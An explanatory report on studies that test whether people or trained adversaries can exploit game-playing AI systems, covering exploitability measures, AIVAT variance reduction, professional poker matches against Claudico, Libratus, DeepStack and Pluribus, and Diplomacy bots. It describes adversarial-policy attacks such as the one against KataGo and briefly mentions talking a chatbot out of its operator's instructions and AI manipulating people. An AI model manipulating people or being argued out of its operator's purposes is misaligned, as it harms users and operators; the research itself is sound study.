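# What repeated-interaction studies with people show about whether AI can be exploited or manipulated

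## What it means to exploit an AI, and why repeated play is used to test it

In a repeated-interaction study, the same people meet the same AI system over many episodes, each a complete game, hand, round or conversation. The people can watch what the system does, guess at its habits and change their own behaviour to profit from them. Researchers have run such studies with poker programs, programs for the board game Diplomacy, video-game agents and language models. Some have drawn strong conclusions. For example, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) called their Diplomacy program "unexploitable by expert humans" in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. A few ideas from game theory determine what such a claim means and how much play it would take to support it.

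Researchers run these studies because a system that does well against ordinary opponents may still do badly against someone who has studied it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which played well above the level of top professionals. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it lost to human amateurs. It won by steering KataGo into one kind of blunder. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, unaided, to beat top programs.

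Most reports of superhuman play are based on games against ordinary opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a fast online strategy game that ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings, won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results show that the agent is stronger than the people who play the game. But as KataGo's case shows, ladder results like these cannot establish how it would fare against an opponent who cared only about finding one weakness in it.

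### Policies, best responses and the formula

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a player or an AI uses to choose its actions. "Play rock four times in ten" is part of a policy, and a neural network that turns a chess position into a move is a policy. A fixed policy stays the same throughout a study and does not adjust to the person playing against it. It may still be hard to predict, because it can include randomness.

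An opponent's task is easier than in a real contest when every other player's policy is fixed. Gray and colleagues explain that the game then becomes a one-player problem, because the others' moves are chance events with fixed odds. The best response is the policy that earns the most against those fixed policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

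Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that condition. Gray and colleagues define it as the average gain from a best response when all the other players keep to the policy:

$$e(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_{\pi_i^*}\, v_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i})-v_i(\pi)\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the policies of all $N$ players together; when a study tests a single AI, copies of that AI fill every seat. $v_i(\pi)$ is the average payoff to seat $i$ if everybody keeps to their policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everybody except the player in seat $i$, and $\pi_i^*$ is any policy that player might switch to. The "max" selects the switch with the highest average payoff. Subtracting $v_i(\pi)$ gives the gain from switching, and dividing the sum by $N$ averages that gain over the seats, which matters in games where some seats are better than others. A result of zero means that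 nobody can gain by switching alone, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Writers on two-player poker often use a different baseline. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), define a strategy's exploitability as how much more it would lose to a worst-case opponent than an exact solution of the game would. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, both definitions give the same average because either baseline sums to zero over the two seats. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use this fact to compute exploitability without first solving the game. They also warn against treating the number as a measure of strength. A fine chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best-responding opponent beats both every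 time, even though the winning line against the first is harder to find.

### A worked example

Suppose a bot plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and each round pays +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. An opponent who always gives the same answer earns, on average:

- with rock, 0.30 (against scissors) − 0.30 (against paper) = 0
- with paper, 0.40 (against rock) − 0.30 (against scissors) = 0.10
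- with scissors, 0.30 (against paper) − 0.40 (against rock) = −0.10

Always playing paper is therefore the best response. If two copies of the bot played each other, each would average zero, so either player would gain 0.10 points a round by switching to always playing paper. That gain is the bot's exploitability.

Seeing that gain in the results takes longer than one might expect. Paper produces a win or a loss in 70% of rounds, so the average squared payoff is 0.70. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 0.70 − 0.10² = 0.69, and the square root of that, about 0.831, is the typical swing of a single round. Over $n$ rounds the standard error of the average (the typical size of the luck left in it) is $0.831/\sqrt{n}$. By a common convention, researchers take a gain seriously once it stands 1.96 standard errors above zero. That requires

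$$0.10 = 1.96\times\frac{0.831}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \sqrt{n}\approx 16.3,\qquad n\approx 265.$$

After 30 rounds, the tester expects to be 3 points ahead, but luck typically moves the score about 4.5 points in either direction. After 265 rounds, the tester still has only a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, because the actual average falls below 0.10 points per round about as often as above it. An 80% chance takes about 540 rounds. These figures assume the tester plays paper from the first round, but a real tester would first have to notice that rock comes up too often.

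### Why testers come back for more

Repeated play is used both to find a weakness and to show that the profit from it was not luck. Developers came to insist on it after AIs that had beaten top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 began to lose as people gained experience against them, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) recall in their paper on the six-player poker program Pluribus. Facebook AI (2019), announcing the same program, concluded that an AI must also win when its opponents have had time to adapt. Some studies schedule time for analysis between games. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports a twenty-game match of Fog of War chess, a variant with hidden pieces, spread over two days so that the top human player could analyse the first ten games overnight.

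People's win rate in such a study is a lower bound on how exploitable the AI is, because the best possible opponent might win more, perhaps far more. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 218 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven bots. Every bot followed a definite rule 90% of the time, so anyone who knew the rule could have won about nine rounds in ten. People won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds against four bots whose rules depended only on a previous move. They won 41.3% and 39.7% against two bots whose rule changed according to whether the bot had just won, lost or tied. Against the last bot, whose rule combined the previous result with its own previous change of move, people won 34.1%, no better than guessing. That bot was about as exploitable as the others, but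 human results alone would suggest that it couldn't be exploited.

More rounds might not have helped, because they average out luck but do not help a tester who never thinks of the right hypothesis. Cross and colleagues gave the same task to an agent built on a language model, and its successes and failures were much like people's. When they described the bots' rules to it in plain words, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven. The agent's main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right hypothesis rather than acting on it, and Cross and colleagues suggest that people may have the same difficulty.

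Adversaries trained to exploit an AI can also miss weaknesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a network trained to beat one frozen version of a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and treats the network's winnings as a lower bound because an optimal exploiter could find better exploits. Timbers and colleagues measured how much such methods miss by testing two automated exploiters against very simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a policy of always calling, their learned exploiter recovered 69% of the possible gain, while an older method with hand-coded poker knowledge recovered 99%. Against a policy of random moves, the learned exploiter recovered 99% and the older method 65%, so neither method alone was a reliable measure of exploitability.

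In small enough games, the gap can be measured directly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides a player's winnings by the best-response ceiling, the most that anybody with full knowledge of the opponent could win. Someone who earned 0.05 a round from the rock-heavy bot above would score 0.5, half of what was available. The ceiling is known for toy versions of poker, but nobody can compute it for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points. People's winnings in large games therefore can't be scored this way. A sustained win still proves that a weakness exists, but a loss shows only that these people did not profit from one in the episodes they played.

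The arithmetic also assumes that the AI's policy is fixed, which is not true in every study. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents, but Libratus, the two-player poker program in Brown and Sandholm's earlier paper, computed fixes overnight for the bet sizes its opponents had used most. When an opponent learns, trying to exploit it can remove the weakness being tested. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) replays matches between 21 people and a rock-paper-scissors bot that counts how often a player repeats or changes moves, so each use of a strategy makes it easier to predict. The task was to pick a strategy that met a target winning probability. With a target of 55% and 80 extra rounds for testing, one procedure was correct in 8.81% of replays. With 200 extra rounds, no procedure was correct in more than 1.55%.

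People's results can also change during a study because of practice (a learning effect) or because of the order in which they face opponents or conditions (an order effect). Researchers can mistake either effect for a difference between two AIs.

### Why the guarantee stops at two players

No such testing is needed to show that a player who follows a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither side or the players alternate seats. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to play each move a third of the time. Against it, paper wins as often as it loses, so it earns 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 on average, and so do rock and scissors. The guarantee holds because an opponent cannot gain by switching away from an equilibrium strategy, and in a two-player zero-sum game one player's loss is always the other's gain.

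With a third player the last step fails, because your loss may go to somebody else. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Securing Equal Share* with a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets nothing; otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. "Everybody plays 0" and "everybody plays 1" are both Nash equilibria, since anyone who switches alone ends up in the minority. But an AI that always plays 0 with two people who always play 1 loses a point every round, even though it is playing its part in the first equilibrium.

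The exploitability of "always play 0" is zero because the formula lets only one player depart from the policy at a time. Several studies likewise use a single-human setting, in which one person plays against one or more copies of the AI. In games with three or more players, this setting cannot show what two people could do to the AI together, whether or not they planned it. Ge and colleagues also prove that in some games of this kind, no policy can guarantee an equal share against opponents who use fixed but differing strategies.

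The guarantee does not extend to games with more than two players, even when the game is zero-sum. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player whose payoff offsets the other two players' total. Equilibrium play may still do well in practice with more players, but this has to be tested by experiment. Brown and Sandholm took this view of six-player poker and aimed to beat human professionals consistently rather than to reach an equilibrium.

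### Three questions that need different evidence

Everything so far concerns exploiting an AI by play, which means using moves that the rules allow to profit from a regular weakness in its behavior. Poker matches, public gaming challenges and most laboratory economic games provide evidence about this kind of exploitation. No-press Diplomacy, the variant in which players communicate only through their moves, does too.

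Manipulating an AI means using communication to get it to act against the purposes its operator gave it. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into selling below its minimum price has done this. The formula is hard to apply to such cases because the "moves" include every sentence a person might type, and the loss depends on what the operator wanted. The relevant studies have people bargain with a language model or try to argue it out of its instructions. A poker program that doesn't process language provides no evidence about this kind of manipulation, even if it holds up over many hands.

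Manipulation of people by AI runs in the opposite direction, with the AI influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning rather than by offering reasons and evidence. Persuasion experiments are relevant, whether they last one conversation or several weeks, but a change of mind alone does not show which kind of influence caused it. Researchers measure what people come to believe or choose, so they need a comparison group rather than a best response. A bluffing poker program misleads its opponents, but within rules they have accepted, and the matches are scored in chips rather than by changes in belief.

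Some study designs do not separate exploitation from manipulation. In a bargaining game with a chat window, a person may earn more than a fair share by exploiting a pattern in the model's offers or by persuading the model through chat, and the earnings look the same either way. Removing the chat window for half of the participants would help distinguish the two.

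## Professional poker players against AI over thousands of hands

Poker is a good way to test whether people can exploit an AI by playing against it. A hand takes about a minute, chips measure the result exactly, and professionals make their living by finding "leaks", the regular mistakes that cost an opponent money. Jason Les, a professional who has played against the programs Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus, said in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that against a program he could attack any weak area as hard as he liked without caring how ridiculous his strategy looked.

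Three of the four best-known matches used heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other's bet) or raise by any amount up to all their chips. Before the deal, one player must bet the "big blind" and the other the "small blind", which is half as much, and they swap roles after every hand. In these matches, both players started every hand with chips worth 200 big blinds, so each hand was a separate episode with the same stakes.

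### Measuring a win rate

Researchers report results in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/game), where a game is one hand and a milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind. If the big blind is 100 chips, winning 50 mbb/game means winning an average of five chips a hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), professionals regard 50 mbb/game as a sizable margin. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, the average of losing the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500) on alternate hands.

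Margins of that size are hard to distinguish from luck. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a program play a million hands against itself, and the result of a single hand typically varied by about 13 big blinds, or 13,000 mbb. By the calculation used earlier for the rock-paper-scissors bot, a margin of 50 mbb/game would need about 260,000 hands to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, more than twice the 120,000 hands in the longest of the four matches.

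One way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal every hand twice. *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* (Walters and Watts, 2015) describes how this worked in the Claudico match. The professionals played in pairs, and each received the cards that the program held against the other. Partners sat apart so that they could not compare cards. Good cards then helped both sides equally. Some luck remains, for example in whether a rare bluff runs into a strong hand.

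AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, removes more of it. It requires a full record of the hands and the probabilities with which the AI chose its actions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix an estimate of what every situation is worth to the AI, such as its average result there when it plays against itself.
2. For each deal, compare the value of the cards that came with the average value of all the cards that could have come, and take the difference off the result.
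3. Do the same for the AI's own random choices, whose odds the researchers also know.
4. Average over all the private cards the AI could have held at that point, giving more weight to the cards it was more likely to play that way. The opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same.

Leaving out the averaging in step 4, the corrected result of a hand is

$$\text{result}+\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{a}p_k(a)\,u_k(a)-u_k(a_k)\Big)$$

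where $k$ runs over the deals and the AI's choices, $p_k(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$, $u_k(a)$ is the estimated value of the situation after it, and $a_k$ is what actually happened.

Suppose the AI has a one in four chance of completing its hand with the last card. Its position is estimated at +9 big blinds if the card comes and −1 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. If the card comes and the AI wins 10, the correction is 1.5 − 9 = −7.5, and the hand counts as a win of 2.5. If the card doesn't come and the AI loses 1, the correction is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the hand counts as a win of 1.5. The correction reduces the gap between the two results from 11 big blinds to 1.

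The corrections in this example average 0.25 × (−7.5) + 0.75 × 2.5 = 0, and they would average zero whatever the estimates were. Bad estimates therefore leave more luck in the result but do not favour either side. In the million-hand test, AIVAT cut the typical swing from 13 big blinds to about 4, which reduces the 260,000 hands needed to about 25,000. AIVAT cannot remove the luck in the human's random choices, because nobody knows the human's policy.

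### Claudico and the disputed tie

In April and May 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played Les, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk at a casino in Pittsburgh. All four ranked among the top ten players of the two-player game. Each played 20,000 hands, and together they won 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb/game. Ganzfried (2015), one of the program's developers, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie", while the poker press called it a win for the professionals, as in Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World’s Top Bot*.

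The poker press described the result better. Because the result missed the 95% threshold, the range of margins compatible with the data just included zero, but it extended equally far above 92. If Ganzfried's levels are two-sided, as is usual, the range ran from slightly below zero to about 190 mbb/game. The best single estimate was still nearly double what professionals consider sizable. Based on the chip totals in Spice and Watts, Li won about 265 mbb/game, Polk 107 and Kim 35, while Les lost 40. These individual figures are about twice as uncertain as the total, so they are weak evidence of which player had found which weaknesses in the AI.

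Individual hands are better evidence that Claudico had a weakness. Its developers had computed its strategy for a limited set of bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount between two of them, the program treated the bet as one or the other, choosing at random with odds that depended on how close each was. After that, its figure for the pot could be wrong. In one hand that Ganzfried describes, Claudico had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before any shared cards appeared, but was following a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. It folded, although calling would have been profitable with a 25% chance of winning and it had a 33% chance against the cards its opponent held. Each such mistake was unlikely, but Ganzfried thought they could add up against people looking for them. Polk considered the way Claudico handled these in-between bets its biggest weakness.

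The players and developers also suspected weaknesses that may not have lost Claudico any money. It sometimes bet nearly all its chips to win a small pot, as when it bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700. Polk thought it chose the wrong hands for these bluffs. The developers agreed, and removed the very large bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets. Les also said that Claudico "limped", or merely called the big blind as its first action, with too many bad hands, which revealed when its hand was weak. But Ganzfried, citing the players' analysis, reports that Claudico seemed to have profited from the hands it limped. An expert's opinion that a habit is bad is therefore weak evidence that anyone can exploit it, unless somebody also measures the losses it causes.

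The professionals faced a changing strategy, both because of the change to the large bets and because a supercomputer was refining Claudico's play throughout the event. Polk kept notes on moves he had not expected to improve his own strategy.

### DeepStack and the players who stopped early

To test the next program, DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 self-described professional players from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker. They asked each player to complete 3,000 hands online within four weeks in late 2016 and allowed up to four hands at once. The top three players would receive 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. DeepStack calculated its moves during play, but its policy was fixed because the calculation always gives the same probabilities in the same situation.

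Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 mbb/game, with a 95% margin of error of 220. AIVAT put the figure at 486 and cut the margin of error to 40. Its effect is easier to see in the results of individual players, five of whom appear here. Positive numbers are wins for DeepStack in mbb/game, with 95% margins of error:

| Player (3,000 hands each) | Chips won by DeepStack | After AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
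| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

Sturc finished well ahead in chips, but after AIVAT's adjustment for luck, his result was an estimated loss. He was the only one of the eleven players who completed 3,000 hands whose estimated loss was not statistically significant.

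DeepStack clearly beat these players, but it is less clear that they were a hard test of its weaknesses. Two of the eleven finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/game after AIVAT, so they would have done better to fold every hand. Brown and Sandholm note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game, and according to Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up*, the professionals who played Libratus thought that DeepStack had faced weaker competition. The prizes can't have helped much either, because a player out of the running for the top three had no financial reason to keep looking for weaknesses. Of the 33 players, 17 stopped before 1,000 hands. An automated exploiter that the team ran against DeepStack also failed to profit, which is some evidence that the result did not depend only on weak opponents.

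### Libratus and the overnight repairs

Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, faced stronger opponents. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Les, Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, all specialists in the two-player game. It beat each of them and won by 147 mbb/game overall. Brown and Sandholm calculate a p value of 0.0002 by treating the hands as independent. They offer their confidence figures only as a guide to how much luck the game involves, because both sides adapted during the match.

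Each professional was guaranteed $20,000. The other $120,000 of the prize pool was split according to how much better each did than the worst performer of the four. Claudico's opponents had a similar arrangement. This rewarded players for playing well but did little to reward them for sharing a weakness they found in the AI, since nobody's pay would change if all four won the same extra amount by exploiting it.

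The four players shared their discoveries anyway. TribLive's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* reports that they spent hours each night searching the day's hands for weaknesses in Libratus's play. Communications of the ACM notes that the humans did well at times before they lost. They also began to play more aggressively early in the hand. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's two developers, suggested that they did this to avoid the last stages of a hand, where the program was strongest.

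Libratus largely fixed the weakness that had hurt Claudico. In the later betting rounds, it computed a new response to the exact amount an opponent had bet instead of rounding it. Brown and Sandholm tested this on a poker variant small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and it fell from 1,465 mbb/game with the old rounding method to 119. Libratus also scaled its own bets up or down by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand, so its opponents had to keep adjusting to new sizes.

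In the first betting round, however, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets, and the overnight repairs dealt with these. At the end of each day, an algorithm picked three of the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used, favouring those that they had used often and that were far from any size in Libratus's existing plan. It picked three because the available computers could typically handle about that many in 24 hours. It then calculated a strategy for answering each, and Libratus began using the new strategy if the calculation had settled well enough by morning.

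Sandholm described this as patching the top three holes that the professionals had "identified and exploited". But the algorithm chose what to repair by how often players used a bet size and how far that size was from those in the program's plan, without checking whether anyone had made money with it. The number of repairs therefore doesn't show how many weaknesses the professionals found, though their choices did guide the program to places where its strategy was coarse.

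The match tested a program combined with a supercomputer that worked every night and a rule for choosing what to fix. This combination beat four specialists over 20 days, but each version of Libratus played for only about a day, or 6,000 hands. The reported p value implies that a hand typically swung by about 14 big blinds, which gives a day's result a standard error of about 180 mbb/game, more than Libratus's entire winning margin. The professionals could therefore have found a weakness worth 100 mbb/game on one day and lost it the next, and the daily scores would not have shown it.

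The professionals' failure against a program that kept changing does not settle what they could have done to one that stayed the same. Chou, as quoted by GeekWire, felt that the program got better every day. The design is still reasonable to defend, because Brown and Sandholm mostly did not tailor the repairs to these four opponents. They meant the new strategies to be closer to equilibrium and so to work against anybody. If the strategies were closer, the last version should have been the hardest to exploit, but the professionals had almost no time with it. To test it, the developers would have had to freeze it and let the same four people study it for another few weeks.

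### Pluribus, a fixed policy at a table of six

Pluribus, by the same two developers, did not change during testing. It plays six-player no-limit hold'em, where no equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats with professionals who had each won more than $1 million at the game. The players included Les, Dong Kim, Chou and McAulay, so several already had long experience of looking for weaknesses in poker programs.

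In the larger test, five humans at a time played against one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They were drawn from a pool of 13, so each person played about 3,850 hands on average. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track that player's habits without knowing who it was. The players shared $50,000, earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on performance. After AIVAT, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game with a standard error of 25 (p = 0.028).

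The evidence that Pluribus was winning is weaker than the headline suggests, because the p value comes from a one-tailed test, which considers only that possibility. The DeepStack team used a two-tailed test, which would give a p value of about 0.056 for Pluribus, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A one-tailed test is defensible when the question is whether a program makes money. But by the same standard, Claudico's loss would also have been significant if Ganzfried's levels were two-sided, and nobody could have called that match a tie.

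The result also depends heavily on AIVAT. Pluribus lost chips in the match, and Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its raw result as −70 mbb/game with a standard error of 88. The shift from −70 to the AIVAT-adjusted +48 is not suspicious in itself, since luck could easily account for it. But Kim and Sandholm show that researchers who choose the value estimates after seeing the hands can get almost any answer. Using the Pluribus data, they found one set of estimates for each player that made that player a highly significant winner and another that made the same player a highly significant loser. They advise fixing the estimates before the match. They add that the original Pluribus result was correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. Sandholm is also an author of the original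 Pluribus paper.

In the second format, one person played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Elias lost 40 mbb/game (standard error 22, p = 0.033) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20, p = 0.107), so Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant. Their average loss was 32 (standard error 15). Each received $2,000, with another $2,000 for the one who did better. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Ferguson won the bonus. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have lost less because of luck, skill or a cautious habit of folding in difficult situations he did not recognise. If he lost less because he folded cautiously, he was limiting his losses rather than looking for weaknesses in Pluribus's play.

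Pluribus's results in the larger test were fairly steady from day to day, which Brown and Sandholm took as a sign that "the humans were unable to find exploitable weaknesses in the bot". This conclusion is easier to draw for Pluribus than for Libratus because Pluribus's policy was fixed, so a weakness that someone found on the third day would still have been there on the twelfth. Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was its ability to mix its actions at random and do so consistently, which most people cannot do. That might explain why weaknesses would be hard to find.

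However, this inference holds only if 10,000 hands were enough to show any decline. It also treats the humans as one group, though they may have learned different things. AIVAT does not work for players whose policies are unknown, so Brown and Sandholm could not establish any individual's win rate with statistical significance. If only one of the 13 had worked out how to beat Pluribus, the published results would probably not show it. Neither format tested what several people could do to Pluribus by working together, because Elias and Ferguson each played alone and the players in the larger test did not know who else was at the table.

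### Where poker research has gone since

When Pluribus won in 2019, its co-developer Noam Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that his team would "close the books on poker". The developers withheld the program's code because they feared its effect on online poker. Outside researchers looking for weaknesses therefore can't play against Pluribus and have to study the hands it played.

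In 2026, Kim and Sandholm used the Pluribus hands to test a way of giving less weight to hands where the value estimates are uncertain. Even without Pluribus's action probabilities, their method needed about 43% fewer hands than equal weighting to reach the same level of confidence. They estimated Pluribus's win rate at −22 mbb/game, but with a standard error of 75, the estimate was still far too imprecise to confirm or contradict the original result. Recording the AI's action probabilities in a new match could make each hand much more informative, whether the AI is a specialised poker program or a language model. The existing matches are weak evidence of how a language model would fare, because all four programs got their moves from algorithms that solve a mathematical model of poker, whereas a language model is trained on text.

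## Diplomacy: experts against six copies, and anonymous play in leagues

The board game Diplomacy tests cooperation, which poker mostly leaves out. Meta AI describes it as a mixture of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. Seven players each command a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit, including another player's, and players rarely get far without such support. In the full game ("full-press"), players negotiate in private before writing their orders, but their promises are not binding. No-press Diplomacy leaves out the negotiation.

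Many games end in a draw. Most of the studies below then give player $i$ a share of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centres that player holds. If four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the first gets 144/324 = 44% and the last 16/324 = 5%. An outright winner gets 100%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so an equal share is 14.3%.

### Two experts against six copies of SearchBot

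SearchBot, the program that Gray and colleagues said expert humans could not exploit, plays the no-press game. Its neural network, the "blueprint", imitates above-average players from 46,148 online games. On each turn, the blueprint supplies a shortlist of plausible orders for every power. SearchBot then simulates hundreds of rounds of choices, each time shifting probability towards orders that would have done better against the other powers' choices. It values the resulting positions by assuming that everybody follows the blueprint from the next turn on.

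To see whether experts could find weaknesses, Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. One person at a time played against six copies of the same bot. The two experts played 35 games against each of three bots, five with each power, and always met the bots in the order shown here. DipNet is an older imitation network from another team. The figures are the experts' average scores:

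| Six copies of | All 35 games | Experts' best power | Experts' worst power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | Italy (60%) | France (20%) |
| The blueprint | 22.5% | Turkey (40%) | France (4.3%) |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | France (40%) | The other six (0% each) |

The experts' 5.7% score against SearchBot would result from two outright wins in 35 games, and all of it came from games they played as France. They scored this low even though SearchBot was on a quick setting, taking about two minutes a turn instead of the 20 it typically used in slower online games. However, they had earned their titles in full-press Diplomacy, where negotiation skill matters a lot.

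SearchBot clearly outplayed the experts, but their score is little evidence of how exploitable it is. By the formula given earlier, a bot's exploitability here is the best responder's average score minus 14.3%, an equal share among seven players. It can never be negative, since a player could always copy the bot and collect that share. The experts scored 5.7%, less than a seventh copy of SearchBot would have, so this sets no useful lower bound.

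The blueprint's results are more informative, because Gray and colleagues also trained an adversary against it. The adversary began as a copy of the blueprint and learned by trial and error to beat six other copies that never changed. With the blueprint on the same randomness setting as in the experts' games, the adversary scored at least 54%, or at least 39.7 points above an equal share. The experts had gained 8.2 points over an equal share, about a fifth as much.

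The adversary probably didn't exploit the blueprint as fully as possible. Another program, BRBot, averaged 69.3% against six blueprints, though on a less random setting. On each turn, it works out which of its likely orders would do best if every other player followed the blueprint. BRBot did nearly as well against DipNet, at 67.3%, whereas the experts found the blueprint much harder to beat than DipNet. BRBot has an advantage against the blueprint because it was designed around it. Still, the comparison suggests that the experts' scores fell partly because the blueprint played better, not only because it had fewer weaknesses.

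If the experts missed four-fifths of the available gain against the blueprint, they could have missed much of it against SearchBot too. Gray and colleagues could not check this directly, because training an adversary takes a huge number of games and SearchBot typically needs at least a minute per turn even on its fastest settings. Instead, they trained a faster network to imitate SearchBot, then trained an adversary that scored at least 42% against the imitation. They argue that SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable because the imitation is a weaker player. That is plausible, but an adversary could score well below 42% against SearchBot and still score well above 14.3%.

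Better evidence came a year later from the same laboratory. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a bot that learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. One copy of it averaged 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, which used the same search settings as in the experts' games. That score puts SearchBot's exploitability at 22 points or more, even though the new bot had not trained against it.

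SearchBot can be exploited, but the later result does not contradict the abstract's claim that it is "unexploitable" by "expert humans". That claim rests on two people who each played alone and who had already overlooked most of the blueprint's weaknesses.

### France against Austria, with unlimited practice

The experts may have needed more time. Bakhtin and colleagues gave people as much time as they wanted in France against Austria, a popular two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. Because there are only two players, the guarantee for equilibrium play applies again. Their program for this version, DORA, learned entirely by playing against itself.

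Five of the version's leading players took part, ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th on webdiplomacy.net. They could play any number of practice games before the official ones. In 26 official games, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. It averaged 87% overall, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices. The correction resembles the third step of AIVAT, and the team committed to it before compiling the results. None of the five players had a winning record, but each played too few games to support a firm conclusion about that player.

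Trained adversaries did far better. This time the team made training fast enough to attack DORA itself rather than an imitation. One adversary treated DORA as a black box and won 77.0% of its games. Another started from DORA's own networks, used DORA's move probabilities on each turn, and won 90.5%. When DORA also searched during play for moves it might have overlooked, the second adversary still won 85.8%.

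The people had no access to DORA's networks, so the fairest comparison is between their 22% and the black-box adversary's 77.0%. The people lost heavily even though they were strong players with unlimited practice. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that beating a fixed program is much easier than building one that is hard to beat, because the attacker doesn't have to keep its own play unpredictable. This makes the adversaries' success less surprising, but also makes it more striking that the people failed to beat DORA consistently.

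Human players found at least one weakness in an earlier version of DORA. In one game, the program was playing France and had an army deep in enemy territory, next to Austria's supply centres. It rated its position highly because none of the Austrian moves on its shortlist could both dislodge the army and cut off its escape. But of Austria's more than four million possible combinations of orders, two would do both, by forcing the army back towards a province that France was about to block with its own unit. People quickly saw this reply. The developers then had the program look for new moves by making small local changes to good ones, and the final version found the reply by itself. As with Libratus, people's discoveries helped improve the program that later players faced.

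### Why six copies can be a misleading opponent

The same training method gave a very different result in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues tested other bots one at a time against six copies of a seven-player DORA, and the bots that had learned from human games scored between 0.0% and 3.2%. By the experts' test, DORA would have looked even harder to exploit than SearchBot.

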